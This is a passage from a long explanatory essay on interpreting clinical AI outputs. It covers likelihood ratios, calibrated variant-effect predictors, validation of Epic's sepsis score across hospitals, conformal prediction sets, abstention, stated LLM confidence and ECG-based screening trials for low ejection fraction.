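A likelihood ratio lets the clinician start from their own estimate for the patient. If symptoms and history suggest a 20% chance, the odds are 1 to 4, and a flag with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises them to 2 to 1, or 67%. This only works when the clinician's estimate and the score rest on different evidence. A doctor who suspects infection because of a fever, and then applies the likelihood ratio of a score that also uses temperature, counts the fever twice.

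Flags also discard information about how high the score was. Suppose that 8 of the 16 true alarms and 8 of the 98 false ones come from very high scores, and the rest from scores just above the cut-off. A very high score then means a 50% chance of disease and a score just above the cut-off means 8%, but patients in both groups get the same flag.

A *probability* avoids this and requires no arithmetic from the reader. But it must be *calibrated*, meaning that about 14% of the patients given a probability of 14% have the disease. A system can rank patients well without being calibrated. Researchers usually measure ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If a developer halved every probability from a calibrated system, the AUC would stay the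 same, but the probabilities would be badly wrong.

A probability also depends on local prevalence. In a clinic where the disease is five times rarer, the flag in the example would be right 3% of the time instead of 14%. The likelihood ratio of 8 carries over better to other clinics, though not perfectly, because sensitivity and specificity change when patients are sicker or have other illnesses.

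Doctors are often bad at this reasoning. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (1978), Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely a person with a positive test result is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test is falsely positive in 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2%, because there are some 50 false positives for each true one. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95%.

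Physicians seem to reason better from counts than from percentages. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, gave 48 physicians diagnostic problems in both forms. The physicians reasoned correctly in 10% of cases with percentages and 46% with counts of people. Even with counts, more than half of the answers were wrong, although the problems included every number the physicians needed. A clinician looking at a red flag on a ward usually has none of those numbers, so a system that displays "16 of 114 patients with this flag had the disease" would be a large improvement on the flag alone.

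### Turning computer scores about genes into evidence

Geneticists have worked out in unusual detail how to turn a raw score into a likelihood ratio for missense variants, which are changes in DNA that swap one building block of a protein for another. Some are pathogenic, meaning they cause disease, and others are benign. Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) note in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* that about 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public database, are still of uncertain significance. Computer programs can score almost any variant. One of them, REVEL, combines the predictions of several others into a number between 0 and 1, but a REVEL score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the variant causes disease.

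Guidelines for clinical laboratories from 2015 grade each piece of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, and give rules for combining the grades. They allowed computer predictions only the lowest grade. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) assigned numbers to these grades for ClinGen, which issues recommendations on interpreting variants.

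They started from the usual rule:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

They estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic, which gives starting odds of 0.0441/0.9559 = 0.0461. They set the likelihood ratio for very strong evidence at 1,124. The ratio for each lower grade is the square root of the one above it, which gives 33.5 for strong, 5.8 for moderate and 2.4 for supporting. Two supporting pieces of evidence therefore equal one moderate piece, and two moderate pieces equal one strong piece. They chose 1,124 so that the combinations the guidelines call "likely pathogenic" would generally reach a probability of 90%, and those called "pathogenic" 99%.

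Pejaver and colleagues next worked out which scores qualify for which grade. They collected 11,834 variants that laboratories had already classified, leaving out those known to have been used to train the programs. They then moved a narrow window along each program's scale and compared how often pathogenic and benign variants fell inside it, adjusting for pathogenic variants being far more common in ClinVar than in the population. A score received a grade only if the cautious end of the estimate reached the required ratio at that score and at every higher one. When they tested the grades on 9,114 newer variants, the grades held up almost everywhere.

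*Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the newer programs AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY. It also added a level between moderate and strong, because the next edition of the guidelines will use points, each of which multiplies the odds by 2.4.

| Evidence that a variant is pathogenic | Points | Likelihood ratio, at least | Probability, starting from 4.41% | REVEL score | AlphaMissense score |
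|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.4 | 10% | 0.644–0.772 | 0.792–0.905 |
| Moderate | 2 | 5.8 | 21% | 0.773–0.878 | 0.906–0.971 |
| Between moderate and strong | 3 | 13.9 | 39% | 0.879–0.931 | 0.972–0.989 |
| Strong | 4 | 33.5 | 61% | 0.932 or more | 0.990 or more |

Suppose a patient has a variant with a REVEL score of 0.80, which is moderate evidence. The odds rise to 0.0461 × 5.8 = 0.267, a probability of 21%. If a laboratory experiment then adds strong evidence that the variant damages the protein, the odds become 0.267 × 33.5 = 8.9, a probability of about 90%. In points, moderate evidence counts as 2 and strong evidence as 4, for a total of 6. Teaching slides from the Mayo Clinic (2026) classify 6 to 9 points as "likely pathogenic" and 10 or more as "pathogenic". As with the fever, the sum is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent.

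The calibration showed that some cut-offs were poor. The developers of CADD, a widely used program, recommended treating a score of 20 as a sign of harm. Pejaver and colleagues found a likelihood ratio of 0.157 at that score, which means the score was about six times more common among benign variants than among pathogenic ones. A laboratory that followed the recommendation would have counted moderate evidence against disease as evidence for it. The default cut-offs of AlphaMissense and ESM1b did not reach even the supporting grade. AlphaMissense labels variants "likely pathogenic" from a score of 0.564, and Bergquist and colleagues object that the phrase already has a clinical meaning, which is a probability of at least 90%. In their calibration, a variant with a score of 0.564 has a probability of being pathogenic below about 10%.

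Even a variant at the bottom of the strong range has a 39% chance of being harmless. Some geneticists worried that the new rules would produce too many strong predictions, but *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* examined the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases and found a median of one per person, which seems manageable. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, still describe predictions as supporting evidence only and argue that prediction alone cannot establish what a variant does. That is true, but the guidelines never classify a variant on a prediction alone, and a likelihood ratio of 33.5 is equally informative whether it comes from a computational prediction or a laboratory test.

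The grades have their own hidden assumptions, however. Laner (2026) lists the odds from the original 2018 scheme, which put strong evidence at 18.7 instead of 33.5. That scheme assumed that 10% of variants were pathogenic before any evidence was considered. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* used the 2018 values to calibrate a newer program. The program's "strong" therefore requires little more than half the likelihood ratio of ClinGen's, and a laboratory that gives both 4 points would be giving equal weight to evidence of different strengths.

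A larger problem is that one set of cut-offs may not suit every gene. Chen and colleagues estimated the starting probability separately for 648 genes and found values from almost 0 to 32%. They then recalibrated REVEL, AlphaMissense and a third program for 2,769 genes. For 132 genes they had enough known variants to calibrate at least one program on the gene itself, and for the rest they pooled parts of proteins in which the programs' scores had similar distributions. In *MSH2*, a gene linked to inherited cancer, the general REVEL cut-offs gave evidence in the right direction for 53% of known variants, compared with 93% for the gene's own cut-offs. Few genes will have improved that much, but the example shows that a score that is well calibrated on average can still be misleading for the gene a patient is worried about.

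### One sepsis score in different hospitals

Hospitals have had the same problem with the sepsis score from Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records across much of the United States. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the software recalculates it every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the cut-off at which staff receive an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version of Epic's model, released in 2018, at the University of Michigan's hospital. At a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays and missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, too low for even ClinGen's supporting grade. The AUC was 0.63, although Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

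The dispute was partly about what the number meant. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can do well by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis, which is little help to them. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores produced after treatment began.

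In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data. The new version ranked patients better than the old one in all four systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. For each system, the researchers then looked for the score at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the study's other figures.

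| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | about 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | about 5 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | about 9 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | about 14 | 20% |

With these cut-offs, a patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A nurse who moved between them would have to learn a new cut-off. The last two columns show why a single measure of quality can mislead. An alert is far stronger evidence of sepsis at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but it is right less often because fewer of MetroHealth's patients have sepsis.

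Like eGFR, the score fails for some patients. Epic advises against relying on it in the first hour unless a blood count is available. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, so the researchers had to exclude them. The study's definition of sepsis also depended on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, which the live alerts may have prompted, so the results could overstate the model's performance.

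The same score can also mean different things within one hospital system. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Under the definition used to train the model, 5,832 of these visits involved sepsis, compared with 3,881 under the public health surveillance definition and 2,366 under the hospital quality-reporting definition. At a cut-off of 9, the model flagged about 42,000 visits, and 11.4% of them involved sepsis under the training definition. Under the quality-reporting definition, the share could have been at most about 6%, even if the model had caught every case. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The positive predictive value never rose above 50%, even at scores that few patients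 reached.

Finally, a model's measured performance depends on whether researchers count patients or alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version without local training at three hospitals around Boston, using a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. When they judged the model by each patient's highest score, they found six false alerts for every true one and an AUC of 0.86. But clinicians see alerts as they come, before a patient's highest score for the stay is known. When the researchers judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one and an AUC of 0.62.

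The usual method overstates the model's accuracy because it ignores false alarms in patients who develop sepsis more than eight hours later. Many hospitals silence further alerts for a while after the first to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

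## Reporting uncertainty and declining to answer

Suppose an AI system estimates a 44% chance that a patient has an allergy. Even if the estimate is well calibrated, the clinician cannot tell from it whether another test would help or whether the system has learned from enough similar patients. Developers can design a system to report more, for instance by listing every answer it cannot rule out, or to decline the case and pass it to a person.

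### Uncertainty that more data would reduce

*Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* has examples of two kinds of uncertainty. Its model uses two blood measurements: IgE, an antibody involved in allergy, and eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. For people with middling IgE and normal eosinophils, it gives a 44% chance of allergic sensitisation, because some people with these results are sensitised and others are not. More training cases would only make the 44% more precise. For people with low IgE and very high eosinophils, the estimate comes from only 36 participants, and more cases could change it a lot.

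Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. In text classification experiments, *JUCAL* (2026) found that estimates of epistemic uncertainty fell as the training data grew, while estimates of aleatoric uncertainty usually did not. Many researchers therefore define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that in some cases no amount of the same data helps. If a model has learned only from adults, data from another million adults may reveal nothing about how a disease looks in children, though data from a few children might.

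Clinicians need a slightly different distinction, between uncertainty that more data on this patient would reduce and uncertainty that would remain after every available test. The 44% is irreducible only for someone who has just those two blood measurements, and a skin test might settle the question. Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, propose that a system should request missing data when it would reduce the uncertainty. Otherwise, the system should tell the clinician that the remaining uncertainty is biological variation, to prevent pointless tests. Their proposal has not been tested in a trial. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, most clinical systems still merge both kinds of uncertainty into one confidence score.

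### Building a prediction set

A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual way to build one is *split conformal prediction*, which works with any model that gives each possible answer a probability. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the procedure, in which α is the acceptable rate of misses, here 0.1:

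1. Set aside *n* patients whose right answer is known and whom the developers did not use to train the model. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each of them, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
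4. For a new patient, calculate the same score for every possible answer, and keep each answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%.

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the score of that patient's right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, that score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the right answer. This holds even for a poor model, but its sets will be larger.

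In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 calibration cases, so the threshold was the 901st smallest score. One task was to sort breast cancers into four categories, based partly on HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target. For one patient, a model that read microscope images gave 36.8% to "hormone-positive, HER2-low" and 36.4% to the correct category, "hormone-positive, HER2-negative". Showing only the top answer would have wrongly suggested that the patient was eligible for the drug trastuzumab deruxtecan.

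The threshold was 0.860, so the set included every answer with a probability of at least 14%. It contained both of these categories and "indeterminate", and left out only "triple negative", whose probability could have been at most 12.8%. Hu and colleagues interpret this set as a reason to test further before treatment, either by staining the tissue for HER2 or by counting copies of the HER2 gene. More data on the patient would reduce this kind of uncertainty, and the test is standard.

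Across the whole breast cancer task, the top answer was right for 64% of patients and the set contained the right answer for 90%, with an average of two of the four categories in each set. When the top answer was wrong, the set still included the right one in 72.6% of cases. This figure was 87.3% on another task, identifying the part of the lung that a biopsy came from, but those sets contained on average 2.55 of the three possible answers. Since the top answer is always in the set, a set of that size with the other answers chosen at random would include the right one about 78% of the time when the top answer was wrong. The same rough calculation gives 33% for the breast cancers, so those sets were much more informative.

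### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over patients like the calibration cases. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe it as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. No method can guarantee 90% for every individual patient without further assumptions about the data.

A guarantee that holds on average may not hold for a particular case. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) describes a system that predicts premature birth from electrical signals in the womb. Its prediction sets contained the right answer close to 90% of the time, but 72.7% of them listed both "premature" and "not premature". A set that lists both is always right but tells the doctor nothing, so all the errors must be among the 27.3% of sets with a single answer. If overall coverage was exactly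 90%, those single answers were right only (0.90 − 0.727)/0.273 = 63% of the time. A doctor who saw one of them under a "90% guarantee" would probably trust it far too much.

Coverage can also differ between groups. Suppose 900 patients have a common disease and 100 have a rare one. If the sets contain the right answer for 850 of the patients with the common disease and 50 of those with the rare one, overall coverage is 90%, but coverage for the rare disease is only 50%. One remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each diagnosis, using only calibration patients who had that diagnosis.

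Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, used a model to produce sets of possible categories for 3,434 people in a Canadian research network. Of these people, 83% had Parkinson's disease, 12% were healthy, and 5% were in an "atypical" group, mostly of related disorders. The typical record lacked three-quarters of its possible entries. The model's single best answer was right for 89% of all records but only 10% of atypical ones. With separate thresholds, the sets contained the right answer for 98% of the atypical records and averaged 1.85 of the three categories.

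Such thresholds are unstable when groups are small. Each calibration had only about 34 atypical patients and a target of 95% for them. The position is then ⌈35 × 0.95⌉ = 34, so the threshold was the highest score in the group, and one unusual patient could determine it. Bi and colleagues also combined the lists from 21 analyses that made different assumptions about the missing entries. The combined lists were about one category longer for records with the most missing information than for those with the least, which suggests where completing the record might help.

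The guarantee also does not carry over to a hospital with different patients or scanners, because a new patient's score there is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere among the calibration scores. Clinicians cannot tell this from the set itself, so the new hospital has to calibrate again on its own patients.

### How many cases a guarantee needs

The mathematical guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, so developers with little data may be tempted to rely on it. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that the guarantee is an average over many repeated calibrations, whereas a hospital will usually calibrate once and then use the same threshold for years. They tested this on images of colon tissue with a target coverage of 90%. With ten calibration cases, 19% of calibrations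 gave coverage below 85%, but with 200 cases the problem disappeared.

The 19% is close to what theory predicts. With ten cases, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, so coverage is below 85% when all ten fall within the lowest 85% of the population's scores. The chance of that is 0.85^10, or about 20%. With the 99 cases of the earlier example, the chance of coverage below 85% is still about 6%.

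Good coverage doesn't ensure safe decisions, because a system may recommend routine follow-up even when its prediction set includes melanoma. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) therefore measure how often a system chooses a harmful action for patients with a severe condition. They certify that this rate is below a limit only when there are enough cases to support the claim.

Suppose the limit is 1% and a system has made no harmful errors so far. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of *n* severe cases in a row without an error would be 0.99^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%, this chance must be at most 5%:

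n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.99) = 298.1

This requires 299 severe cases without an error, or 473 if there is one error. If 2% of patients have the condition, finding 299 cases means examining about 15,000 people.

Li and Yu needed even more cases because they compared many decision rules, and the best one could look safe by chance. They corrected for this by dividing the 5% chance of a false claim among all the tests.

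| Images | Severe cases available | Error-free cases needed for a 1% limit | Error-free cases needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 366 | 1,233 | 242 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 1,015 | 199 |
| Retinal photographs | 65 | 918 | 180 |

None of the three collections could support a 1% limit, however well the system performed. At 5%, Li and Yu certified the overall claims for chest X-rays and skin lesions. They refused to certify the claim for squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, because the system had made no errors in 42 cases but would have needed at least 59 such cases, even without the correction for multiple tests. Li and Yu used old images and modelled decisions, so the certificates cover what the system would have recommended, not what happened to patients.

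### Declining to answer

"The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complains in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. Laboratories do have a way to withhold a doubtful answer, as when the haemolysis index blocks a potassium result. The equivalent in AI is *abstention*: the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. A stricter threshold usually means fewer errors among the answers and more work for people. (Researchers often call the share of cases answered "coverage" as well, which is easy to confuse with the coverage of a prediction set.)

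*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for this trade-off. The system it describes outlines infected areas on magnetic resonance scans. To estimate the system's uncertainty, the researchers ran it many times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how uncertain the pooled result was at each pixel. They counted an outline as unreliable if it overlapped too little with a radiologist's. The table shows what would happen if physicians reviewed every outline above an uncertainty threshold, based on 50 patients from two other hospitals. The middle column and the 37% in the first row are calculated from the study's sensitivities, specificities and predictive values.

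| Uncertainty threshold | Outlines passed to a physician | Unreliable outlines among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0% | about 37% |
| 0.60 | about 37% | 14% |
| 0.52 | about 44% | 11% |
| 0.40 | about 54% | 7% |

Duan and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.52 and suggest that outlines scoring below it could go straight to automated measurement and surgical planning. That seems too lenient, because about one in ten of those outlines would be unreliable. With so few patients, the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 27%. Duan and colleagues also warn that the threshold applies only to their own model and type of scan.

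How often a system refers patients also depends on the penalty set for referral. When Li and Yu set it very low, their system referred every patient. Better uncertainty estimates can reduce the burden on staff. *JUCAL* notes that shortening prediction sets from an average of 1.2 answers to 1.1 could halve the cost of human review, if staff must review every case except those with a single answer.

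Declining to answer helps only if the system is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If the system for premature birth answered only when its set of possible answers contained just one, it would decline 73% of cases, and more than a third of its remaining answers would still be wrong.

### Confidence stated by language models

An LLM can output a confidence level in words or as a number, which is convenient because the user doesn't need access to the model's internals. But the model generates this confidence level as text, like the rest of its answer, and it may be only weakly related to how often the model is right.

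*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on multiple-choice questions about medical images. On the hardest test, MedGemma-4B answered 24% of questions correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 66 percentage points. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged almost 90%.

They then trained the models to give better estimates. A model answered each training question ten times, and the share of correct answers became the target for its stated confidence. If it was right seven times, it should state 70%. The penalty grew with the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the target. They also repeated the questions with the image blacked out, so that the model would learn to state less confidence when the evidence was missing. The AUC in the table measures how well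 stated confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

| Test for MedGemma-4B | Accuracy before training | Gap between confidence and accuracy, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (source of the training questions) | 71% | 15 and 18 points | 0.63 and 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 46% | 45 and 10 points | 0.53 and 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 24% | 66 and 18 points | 0.49 and 0.51 |

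On the hardest test, training removed most of the model's overconfidence, but its confidence scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. None of the other methods that Senoglu and colleagues tried did better. A model that stated 24% confidence for every question would be perfectly calibrated on this test, but a clinician would still not know which answers to check. Having the model decline to answer when its confidence is low would not help either, because raising the threshold would remove right and wrong answers alike.

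These models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may judge their own answers better. The pattern is still discouraging, because the models' stated confidence was least informative on the questions they most often got wrong.

### How clinicians use displayed uncertainty

A calibrated probability leads fairly directly to a decision, at least for a doctor with no information beyond the model's. The doctor weights the harm of each possible error by its probability and chooses the action with the least expected harm. Hullman and colleagues argue that prediction sets have no such defined best use, because a set doesn't show which of its answers are more likely.

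Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's skin condition has a 1/2 chance of being eczema, a 1/3 chance of being psoriasis and a 1/6 chance of being melanoma. A 95% prediction set then lists only psoriasis and melanoma. The doctor might keep psoriasis twice as likely as melanoma and give the two together 95%, which makes psoriasis 63%, melanoma 32% and eczema 5%. Another doctor might treat the two listed conditions as equally likely. A cautious doctor might ignore the probabilities and choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, probably an urgent biopsy.

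The first calculation repeats the earlier mistake of applying the 95% to this particular set, although it looks the most careful. It would be more useful for the doctor to know how often each diagnosis proved right when the system had produced exactly this set. Developers could print those counts beside the set when they have enough cases. The cautious strategy is mathematically justified for people who want to limit the worst outcome, and Hullman and colleagues accept that this may suit some medical decisions. None of these strategies includes what only the doctor knows, such as how quickly the patch has grown.

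Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that prediction sets can help. In one experiment, people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set. In interviews, clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. But Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on proving coverage and too little on how people decide. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that clinicians often struggle to interpret displays of uncertainty and may ignore them.

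Duan and colleagues tested such a display with nine physicians. Each physician reviewed 30 scans with the AI's outline, half of which also had a coloured map of its uncertainty. With the map, average trust in the outline rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Trust rose most among the residents, the least experienced group.

These results do not show that the physicians made better decisions. The researchers chose ten scans with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones. A useful map should raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the poor ones, and we cannot tell from higher average trust whether that happened. The physicians also rated the outlines' quality higher with the map, 3.7 instead of 3.4, although the map did not change the outlines. They may have saved time by concentrating on the doubtful areas, or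 by looking less carefully at everything else. The map marked the faulty area in four of the five worst outlines, but the study did not measure whether the physicians corrected any of them.

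## Confirming an output with a second test

Sometimes nobody can see in the input what the AI has found, but a different test can show whether it is right. The best-studied example is using an ECG to detect a weak heart, meaning one with a low *ejection fraction*. This is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Doctors can treat a low ejection fraction, but many patients have no symptoms at first. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, measures the ejection fraction but is too expensive to offer everyone.

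Developers train models to detect a low ejection fraction using ECGs from patients who also had an echocardiogram. The echocardiogram provides the correct answers for training and can be used afterwards to check the model's output. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Diagnosing Heart Failure* describes an early model that Attia and colleagues trained on data from 44,959 patients. When they tested it on 52,870 others, its AUC for detecting an ejection fraction of 35% or less was 0.93.

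### What clinicians received in the EAGLE trial

The Mayo Clinic's EAGLE trial tested an ECG model in primary care. *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes the two reports that clinicians could receive. A negative report required no action, and a positive one suggested an echocardiogram. The trial team spent four months designing the reports with practising clinicians and tested them with five clinicians, using real patient data.

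Clinicians also received an email about each positive result. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, 2022), the report in the patient's record briefly described the algorithm and gave a phone number for questions. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* adds that clinicians who took no action received weekly reminders.

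This design makes sense for an output that clinicians cannot check by rereading the ECG, because it directs them to a test that can check it. But "positive", like any flag shown alone, doesn't show how often the echocardiogram turns out to be abnormal.

### What the trials found

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the main results. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to see the AI's results or to work as usual. The teams' patients included 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG as part of ordinary care. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* explains that the model analysed the ECGs in both groups. It flagged about 6% of all patients, and the researchers could also compare these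 flagged patients between the groups.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 13,631 inpatients at a hospital in Taiwan, none of whom were under a cardiologist's care. An on-screen alert told doctors which patients were at high risk. Both trials counted new diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 50% or less, EAGLE within 90 days of the ECG and the Taiwanese trial within 30. The last row of the table, and the Taiwanese figures in the row above it, are calculated from the trials' other results.

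| | EAGLE, with AI results | EAGLE, usual care | Taiwan, with AI results | Taiwan, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Echocardiograms, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| New diagnoses, flagged patients | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| Echocardiograms, flagged patients | 49.6% | 38.1% | 37% | 43% |
| New diagnoses per echocardiogram, flagged patients | about 39% | about 38% | 34% | 20% |

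In EAGLE, flagged patients' echocardiograms were about equally likely to reveal a problem with or without the alerts, so the alerts seem to have worked just by getting clinicians to scan more of these patients. In Taiwan, doctors who saw the alerts scanned slightly fewer flagged patients but found more cases. The alert marked all of these patients as high risk, so something else must have helped the doctors choose whom to scan. Tsai and colleagues point to consultations with cardiologists, which took place for 29.3% of flagged patients with the alerts and 23.5% without them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers decided to look at consultations only after seeing the data.

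*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined these trials with a third, of 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women in Nigeria. New diagnoses were 1.36 times as common with the AI (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.64), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The Nigerian trial is not very comparable to the others because everyone in its AI group had an echocardiogram, which would reveal more cases even if the AI were useless.

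Ahmed and colleagues call the certainty of this evidence high in their text but rate it low in their table. One reason for the low rating is that clinicians knew whether they were receiving AI results. This matters little here, since clinicians have to see an alert to act on it. The trials also used different definitions and follow-up periods, which is a better reason for caution about the exact figure.

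None of this shows that patients became healthier. In Taiwan, 4.3% of patients died within 30 days with the alerts and 4.5% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither of the two large trials was designed to show such a benefit, as Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, another review, finds earlier detection in trials but no improvement in deaths, hospital admissions for heart failure or the use of recommended drugs. Drug use is perhaps the most important of these, since an early diagnosis can hardly help a patient whose treatment stays the same.

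A different kind of ECG alert, which warns physicians about patients at high risk of dying, has done better. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports that a trial of the alert with 15,965 hospital patients met its primary outcome. No second test can confirm a risk of death, so an output can be useful without one. An output that a scan confirms may still not help the patient.

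### Why clinicians did not always order the scan

In both large trials, at least half of the flagged patients had no echocardiogram during follow-up, even when their clinicians had the AI's result. Barry interviewed 29 EAGLE clinicians from the five teams that had followed the advice most often and the five that had followed it least. Clinicians in both groups said much the same things.

Some clinicians were grateful for a diagnosis they would have missed. Others received alerts about patients already known to have heart disease, and one began to ignore the alerts after a couple of these. For patients with cancer or liver failure, an echocardiogram was sometimes not the priority. Clinicians also worried about the cost, and one imagined telling a patient that the echocardiogram was normal and had cost several thousand dollars.

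Many complaints were about how the alerts were delivered. The emails were not linked to the patient's record and arrived outside appointments, so acting on one could mean an extra half-hour telephone call. The alerts went to the primary care clinician even when an emergency department had ordered the ECG, and some clinicians did not know whose job it was to respond. They also found it awkward to telephone patients who felt well and say that a computer had flagged possible heart failure.

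These complaints suggest that a second test is a practical check only if somebody is clearly responsible for ordering it. Clinicians may also have had good reason to skip some of the scans. A clinician who knows that a patient's heart disease is already being treated has information that the model lacks.

### Cases that stay hidden after a negative result

If only patients with a positive output get the second test, nobody finds the cases that the AI missed. Researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* (Alrumayh, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025) shows how large it can be. The study followed 1,007 patients in London, all of whom had a routine echocardiogram and a short ECG recording at the same time. The model was designed to detect an ejection fraction of 40% or less.

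| AI result | 40% or less on echocardiogram | Above 40% on echocardiogram | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84 | 255 | 339 |
| Negative | 15 | 653 | 668 |

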